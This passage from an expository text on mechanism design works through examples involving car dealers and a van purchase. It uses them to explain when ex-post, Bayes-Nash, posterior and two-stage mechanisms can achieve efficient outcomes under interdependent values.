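If $\beta$ were 0.05, the two ranges would run from 0.5 to 0.55 and from 0.6 to 0.65, and any price between 0.55 and 0.6 would separate them. When neighbouring ratings are $1/K$ apart, the efficient auction can have dominant strategies only if $\beta \le 1/K$, while $\beta \le 1$ is enough for an ex-post equilibrium. If ratings can take any value between 0 and 1, any interdependence, however small, rules out dominant strategies in every auction where a dealer's own report affects his chance of winning.

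Auctions of this kind can have other equilibria, many of them inefficient, but Chung and Ely (2019) find conditions under which repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies leaves only the efficient outcome.

### A joint decision without payments

The dealers' auction relies on payments. Without payments, even an ex-post equilibrium is usually unattainable. Gwen and Hugo run a delivery business and are deciding whether to buy a second-hand van. Gwen, who would drive it, has tested the engine. Hugo, who would load it, has measured the space inside. Their types $g$ and $h$ lie between −1 and 1. The van is worth $g + \beta h$ to Gwen and $h + \beta g$ to Hugo, and not buying it is worth 0 to both. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023) use these values for a choice between a safe and a risky option in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*. They show that for any $\beta$ strictly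 between 0 and 1, a rule that does not randomise can have a truthful ex-post equilibrium only if it always makes the same decision.

The proof starts with the case where Gwen's type changes, Hugo's stays the same, and Gwen wants the van both before and after the change. The rule must then give the same decision in both cases. If it led them to buy the van in only one, Gwen could get it in the other by misreporting her type. The same holds if she opposes the van in both cases, and the same argument applies to Hugo.

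Let $\beta$ be 1/2 and consider three cases:

| | Gwen's type | Hugo's type | Worth to Gwen | Worth to Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Case B | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Case C | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Cases A and B differ only in Hugo's type, and he wants the van in both, so the decision must be the same. Cases B and C differ only in Gwen's type, and she opposes buying the van in both, so the decision must be the same there too. The decision must therefore be the same in case A, where both want the van, as in case C, where neither does.

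The rest of the proof extends this to all types. The pairs of types fall into four regions, according to who wants the van. Within a region, one can get from any pair to any other in small steps that each change one type without changing anyone's preference, so the decision is the same throughout. Case B links the region where both want the van to the region where only Hugo does, and that region to the one where neither does. The same argument with the names swapped links the region where only Gwen wants it to the others.

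For other values of $\beta$, suppose Gwen's type is $-\beta/2$ and Hugo's type falls from just above 1/2 to just below it. The van's value to Gwen, $-\beta/2 + \beta h$, changes from positive to negative. Its value to Hugo stays close to $(1-\beta^2)/2$, which is positive, so he wants the van throughout and the decision cannot change. This link between regions fails when $\beta = 0$, because Hugo's type then has no effect on Gwen's preference, and when $\beta = 1$, because the van's value to Hugo then becomes negative at the same point as its value to Gwen.

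Useful rules exist in those two cases. With private values, they can buy the van only if both report that they want it, or let one of them decide. With identical values, they can buy it whenever $g + h$ is positive. Between these cases, even letting Gwen decide alone fails, because she would sometimes change her mind after learning Hugo's type. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, by contrast, still allows a dictator.

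Feng and colleagues extend the result to more people and options. It holds if two conditions are met. Wherever people are indifferent between two options, a slight change in what someone else knows must sway at least one of them. The person swayed and the person whose information changed must also disagree in some nearby cases. These conditions allow members of the same party in a parliament to have identical preferences, provided that the parties differ.

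The result depends on a continuous range of types. If Gwen and Hugo could only have the types −1 and 1, and $\beta$ were 1/2, each would want the van exactly when their own type was 1, so asking both whether they want it would work.

Randomising can help with three options, though not with two. Suppose a third option, such as giving up their stand at a trade fair, gives each of them a payoff of −1 whatever their types. Feng and colleagues give a rule for $\beta = 1/2$ that buys the van with probability $(4+2g+2h)/11$ and picks the unwanted option with probability $(g^2+gh+h^2)/11$. If Gwen reports $r$ instead of $g$, the derivative of her expected payoff with respect to $r$ is $2(g-r)/11$, so honesty is best whatever Hugo's type is. The risk of the unwanted option discourages misreporting, as a payment would, but it lowers their payoffs. If both types are uniform, each gains 1/33 on average,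 compared with 1/4 if they bought the van whenever $g+h$ was positive.

### What payments can repair

Ordinary payments work better here because they can depend on the other person's report. With $\beta = 1/2$ again, if buying the van means Gwen pays half of Hugo's reported type and he pays half of hers, then buying is worth exactly $g$ to her and $h$ to him. Feng and colleagues point out that this makes values effectively private, so truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium when both must agree to buy.

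If Gwen instead receives half of Hugo's reported type when they buy the van, and Hugo receives half of hers, buying is worth $g+h$ to each of them when both report truthfully. They then have the same interests, so truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium if they buy whenever the reported types sum to more than zero. This rule is also efficient, since the van is worth $\tfrac32(g+h)$ to them together, but an outsider has to pay them a total of $\tfrac12(g+h)$ each time they buy it.

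In auctions, efficient ex-post rules exist when each type is a single number and the values satisfy single crossing, which requires that a bidder who values the object most would still do so if her type were higher. In the dealers' auction this holds as long as $\beta$ is at most 1. Suppose instead that $\beta$ is 2, so that each dealer cares more about the other's finding than about their own, and that Walt's rating is 0.5. If Vera's rating is 0.3, the car is worth 1.3 to her and 1.1 to Walt. If her rating is 0.6, it is worth 1.6 to her and 1.7 to Walt. Efficiency therefore requires that she get the car only with the lower rating. But any price that she would accept with the lower rating would also suit her with the higher one, so with the higher rating she would lie and report the lower one.

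### When each person knows two things

Most people who inspect a van learn more than one thing about it. Suppose Gwen knows the condition of the engine, $c$, and how much she values the van for personal reasons, $a$. Hugo knows the size of the loading space, $d$, and his own personal value for the van, $b$. The van earns the business little if it is unreliable or has little room, so each of them would make a profit of $cd$ from it. The van is therefore worth $a + cd$ to Gwen and $b + cd$ to Hugo.

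Payments still work here. If they buy the van, Gwen receives the $b$ that Hugo reports, and Hugo receives the $a$ that Gwen reports. Buying is then worth $a+b+cd$ to each of them, and they can buy whenever this is positive.

But this success depends on a coincidence. Suppose Hugo is also a little happier with a roomy van if Gwen likes it, so that it is worth $b + cd + ad/10$ to him. Gwen's payment can depend only on the decision and on Hugo's report, for the same reason as in the house sale. For any given type of Hugo, she therefore wants the van when $a + cd$ is above some fixed amount. If the engine is slightly better, she stays on the borderline when she likes the van less by $d$ times the improvement. So $d$ is her rate of information substitution between the two things she knows. When her type changes at this rate, the decision must stay on the borderline, so Hugo must stay on his borderline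 too.

Hugo's payment can depend on $a$ and $c$. Let it rise by $y_a$ for each extra unit of $a$ and by $y_c$ for each extra unit of $c$. A unit of $c$ then adds $d + y_c$ to what he gets from buying, and a unit of $a$ adds $d/10 + y_a$. He stays on the borderline only if

$$d + y_c = d\left(\frac{d}{10} + y_a\right).$$

For given $a$ and $c$, many types of Hugo are on the borderline, because a lower $b$ can make up for a higher $d$. The equation must hold for all of them with the same $y_a$ and $y_c$, which depend only on Gwen's report. But it is quadratic in $d$, so it can hold for at most two values of $d$. Without the extra term $d/10$, it holds for every $d$ if $y_a = 1$ and $y_c = 0$, which means paying Hugo exactly $a$.

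Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) prove in *The Limits of ex post Implementation* that when types have several parts and value functions are generic (roughly, almost all of them), the only rules without randomisation that have an ex-post equilibrium are constant ones. If a rule's decision depends on the reports, an ex-post equilibrium requires certain rates of information substitution to coincide for everyone. This requirement gives a system of differential equations that generic value functions do not satisfy, and the functions that do satisfy it stop doing so after a slight change. The obstacle does not arise when each type is a single number, because there is no rate to match.

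Hashimoto (2008), in *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions*, extends the result to people who don't always value an extra dollar equally, such as bidders near their budget limit.

### When the car may stay unsold

The impossibility result covers decisions in which the choice between any two options affects at least two people. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, argues that the sale of an ordinary good is not such a decision. Vera cares whether she gets the car or nobody does, but Walt doesn't. The borderline between those two outcomes therefore has to fit only Vera's rate of substitution, so a rule can depend on the reports even if types have several parts.

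Suppose now that Vera knows her private use for the car, $p_1$, and something about its general quality, $c_1$, while Walt knows $p_2$ and $c_2$. The car is worth $p_1 + c_1c_2$ to her and $p_2 + c_1c_2$ to him, and all four numbers lie between 0 and 1. Efficiency requires that whoever has the higher $p$ gets the car, but no ex-post rule can ensure this. If Walt has $p_2 = 0.55$ and $c_2 = 0.5$, Vera should get the car when her type $(p_1, c_1)$ is (0.6, 0.2), which makes it worth 0.7 to her, but not when her type is (0.5, 0.6), which makes it worth 0.8. Any price she would accept in the first case, she would also accept in the second. *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that if one of them had to get the car, no ex-post rule could depend on their reports at all.

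Bikhchandani's construction lets the seller keep the car when the choice is too close. For a given report from Walt, it groups together all of Vera's types that value the car equally. Walt's value varies within each group, and the rule uses the highest value it could take. In Vera's pivotal group, this highest value equals her own. Her price is her value for the car in that group, and she buys the car if it is worth more than that to her. Walt's price is set in the same way.

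Here Vera's price is $p_2 + c_2$, the highest value Walt could have, which he has when $c_1 = 1$. Walt's price is likewise $p_1 + c_1$. If Vera wants to buy, then $p_1 + c_1c_2$ is above $p_2 + c_2$, which is at least $p_2 + c_1c_2$, so the car is worth more to her than to him. The same holds for Walt, so they can't both want to buy, and the car never goes to the dealer who values it less. If Vera's type is (0.9, 0.5) and Walt's is (0.3, 0.4), the car is worth 1.1 to her and 0.5 to him, and she buys it for 0.7.

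If instead Vera has (0.5, 0.2) and Walt has (0.4, 0.8), the car is worth 0.66 to her and 0.56 to him. But she would have to pay 1.2 and he would have to pay 0.7, so the seller keeps it. If all four numbers are independent and uniform, the seller keeps the car in 39% of cases.

A seller can leave the car unsold less often by accepting that it will sometimes go to the buyer who values it less. Bikhchandani also considers prices of $p_2 + c_2^2$ for Vera and $p_1 + c_1^2$ for Walt, which leave the car unsold in only 12% of cases. In the last example, Vera's price falls to 1.04 and Walt's to 0.54, so Walt gets the car although it is worth more to Vera.

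The construction also works with more than two buyers. It requires that good news in a buyer's type raise his own value at least as much as anyone else's. This condition is a version of single crossing for types with several parts.

### One seller, one buyer and a used car

With a single buyer, the seller also has information that matters. If he must also come out of the deal no worse off, a workable rule is harder to find. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which the only rule that is truthful and voluntary ex post is never to trade.

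Suppose that only the seller knows the condition of the car, $x$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The car is worth $x + 0.1$ to him and $3x$ to the buyer, who pays him directly. When $x$ is 0, there is no sale, because the seller needs at least 0.1 and the buyer would regret paying anything for a car that is worth nothing to her. Now suppose that the rule sometimes sells a car with $x = 0.8$. That seller must receive at least 0.9 per sale. But then a seller with $x = 0$, who gains nothing by being honest, could report 0.8 and get the same price for a car he values at 0.1. So there is no sale at 0.8 either, and the same argument applies to every other $x$, even though trade would be worthwhile 95% of the time.

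The fixed price, which was always available when values were private, fails here because the buyer doesn't know what she is buying. In Bayes-Nash equilibrium, though, a price of 1.1 achieves 99.8% of the total welfare that efficient trade would create, compared with 40% if they never trade. The seller always accepts this price, so his acceptance reveals nothing about the car. The buyer expects a car worth 1.5 and accepts too, but she regrets the deal whenever $x$ turns out to be below 0.37.

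Choosing whether to accept is harder when the other trader's acceptance reveals something about the car's value. Suppose the buyer's type $x_b$ and the seller's type $x_s$ are private and uniform between 0 and 1. The car is worth $x_b + 2x_s$ to the buyer and $x_s + 2x_b$ to the seller, so each trader's value depends more on the other's type than on their own. At a price of 1.5, a buyer who ignores what the seller's acceptance implies expects the car to be worth $x_b + 1$ and accepts when $x_b$ is at least 0.5. Likewise, the seller accepts when $x_s$ is at most 0.5. But if he accepts only when his type is at most 0.5, it is 0.25 on average, and the car is worth $x_b + 0.5$ to her, so she should refuse unless her type is 1. If she accepts only when her type is at least 0.5, it is 0.75 on average, and the car is worth $x_s + 1.5$ to him, so he should refuse unless his type is 0.

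No other price does better. Suppose the buyer accepts when his type is at least $t_b$ and the seller accepts when hers is at most $t_s$. A buyer of type $t_b$ must expect the car to be worth at least the price $p$, so $t_b + t_s \ge p$. A seller of type $t_s$ must expect it to be worth no more than $p$ to her, so $t_s + t_b + 1 \le p$. These inequalities contradict each other. Dobzinski and colleagues introduce this as an example of a price without an equilibrium, but they prove only that the car is never sold in any equilibrium. Always refusing is still an equilibrium, since neither trader loses anything by refusing when the other does. Trade would be worthwhile whenever $x_s$ exceeds $x_b$, but buyers with high types and sellers with low types are the most willing to accept.

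### What Bayes-Nash equilibrium secures

The first of these sales can happen in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but others can't. George Akerlof described the problem in a 1970 paper about used cars. At any given price, the sellers who accept tend to have the worst cars. Dobzinski and colleagues give an extreme version. The car is worth $x^4$ to the seller and $4x^4$ to the buyer, and only the seller knows $x$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. At a price $p$ of at most 1, only sellers who value their car at $p$ or less accept. They value it at $p/5$ on average, so the buyer expects it to be worth $4p/5$ to her and refuses. At a higher price every seller accepts, but the average car is worth only 0.8 to the buyer, so she still refuses. No other voluntary rule with a balanced budget sells the car in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium either, although it is always worth four times as much to the buyer as to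 the seller.

To find out when such failures occur, Dobzinski and colleagues measure how much of each trader's average value comes from their own information, when a value is the sum of one part that depends on the seller's type and another that depends on the buyer's. They then ask what share of total welfare some voluntary Bayes-Nash rule with a balanced budget can always secure:

| Part of the seller's value that he knows himself | Part of the buyer's value that she knows herself | Share of welfare that some rule always secures |
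|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.738, with a fixed price |
| All | Some | At least in proportion to the buyer's part |
| None | None | At least half |
| None | Some | At least in proportion to the part she doesn't know |
| All or some | None | No fixed share |
| None or some | All | No fixed share |

The rules that work either keep a trader's acceptance from revealing too much or apply to a seller who has nothing to learn from it. A seller who already knows what the car is worth to him doesn't need to consider why the buyer accepted. A seller who knows only part of its value has to treat her acceptance as a sign that the car is worth more than he thought, so he asks for more. According to Dobzinski and colleagues, most cases in which both sides know only part of the value are probably as bad. They find that even a small change in what the seller knows can greatly reduce the guarantee.

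The guarantees improve when values depend on the types in a simple way. If they rise in a straight line with each type, some fixed price always secures a constant share of total welfare. (In the example with $x_b + 2x_s$, never trading yields 90% of it, because the car is valuable to the seller too.)

Bikhchandani cites a proof by Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu that when types are independent and have several parts, and values are interdependent, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is inefficient in generic cases.

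### Between average and certainty

Bergemann and Morris showed that requiring a rule to work under all beliefs often amounts to requiring an ex-post equilibrium. A designer often has a fair idea of what people believe, so she may be able to require less. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2012), in *Locally robust implementation and its limits*, study rules that must work only for beliefs close to some benchmark.

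In one of their examples, an option is worth $x(3y-1)$ to Gwen, where $x$ is her type, $y$ is Hugo's, and both lie between 0 and 1. Its value to her rises with $x$ if $y$ is above 1/3 and falls with $x$ if $y$ is below 1/3. Suppose that she gets the option and pays $(3y-1)/2$ if she reports at least 1/2. If she thinks that $y$ is uniform, she expects a gain of $x/2 - 1/4$ from getting the option, which is positive only when $x$ is above 1/2, so honesty is best. The same is true for any belief under which $y$ averages more than 1/3. But if $y$ turns out to be 0, honesty is wrong for almost every type, so honest reporting is not an ex-post equilibrium under this rule.

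This extra room disappears when types have several parts. Jehiel and colleagues show that for almost all value functions of a simple kind, no suitably smooth rule works for all beliefs close to the benchmark. A condition like "$y$ averages more than 1/3" is an inequality, so it still holds after small changes in beliefs. But the condition on rates of substitution is an equality, and if it holds on average for every belief near the benchmark, it must also hold for each type, as ex-post equilibrium requires.

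Another compromise limits what people learn instead of what they believe. In a posterior equilibrium, which Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont introduced in 1987, nobody wants to change her strategy after seeing what the mechanism reveals, such as the others' bids. This is the same as an ex-post equilibrium if the mechanism reveals everyone's type, and the same as a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if it reveals nothing.

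Jehiel and colleagues show that posterior equilibrium can succeed where ex-post equilibrium fails. Vera and Walt have the same two-part types as before, with all parts uniformly distributed. Now one of them must get the car, and a second-price auction with public bids decides who. In equilibrium, each bids what the car would be worth to them on average if the other had made the same bid.

Suppose that Vera's type is (0.05, 0.6), so she bids 0.25, and that Walt wins with a bid of 0.36. Types with any $c_2$ between 0 and 0.9 can bid 0.36, and their average $c_2$ is 0.4. Once Vera sees Walt's bid, she expects the car to be worth $0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.29$ to her, so she does not regret losing. If she learned that Walt's type was (0, 0.9), she would value the car at 0.59 and wish that she had outbid him. The equilibrium holds after the bids are revealed because a single bid reveals too little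 about a type with two parts. The outcome is also inefficient, since the car is worth more to Vera, who has the higher $p$.

### Waiting to see what the deal was worth

Claudio Mezzetti proposed a different solution in 2004, which is to make some of the payments later. With Groves payments for the van, Gwen would receive what the van is worth to Hugo, which the designer has to work out from both their reports. Gwen could therefore get more money by exaggerating the condition of the engine.

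In Mezzetti's scheme, Gwen and Hugo first report their types, and the designer makes the efficient decision based on those reports. If they buy the van, they use it for a while, and then each reports how much it has been worth to them. Each receives the amount that the other reports. Hugo's value for the van depends on the engine's true condition, not on what Gwen said about it. So if Hugo is honest, her own value plus her payment equals the true total value of the decision, and she can do no better than report her type truthfully, whatever his type is. The scheme is efficient even where the generic impossibility result leaves only constant rules, because that result assumes that all payments depend on reports made before the decision.

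The scheme's weak point is Hugo's later report of what the van was worth to him. This report affects only Gwen's payment, so he has no reason to lie but also no reason to be accurate. Gwen could offer him a small favour to inflate the figure. The scheme also assumes that, before the money is due, Hugo can tell what the van has been worth to him. Like other Groves payments, it needs further charges to avoid a deficit.

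Reporting in stages also helps when people can draw attention to things that others have never considered. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, give the example of a building site near a railway station, where workers may find an unexploded wartime bomb. A builder who brings this up changes what everyone else expects the job to cost, so values that were private come to depend on what others know. Pram and Schipper let participants revise their reports after each round and reward a participant who alone raises all the issues that come up. An efficient outcome is then possible, and honesty is the best strategy at every stage as far as each participant can foresee. The usual impossibility doesn't apply because a builder can keep quiet about a problem he has thought of but can't bring up one that has never occurred to him.
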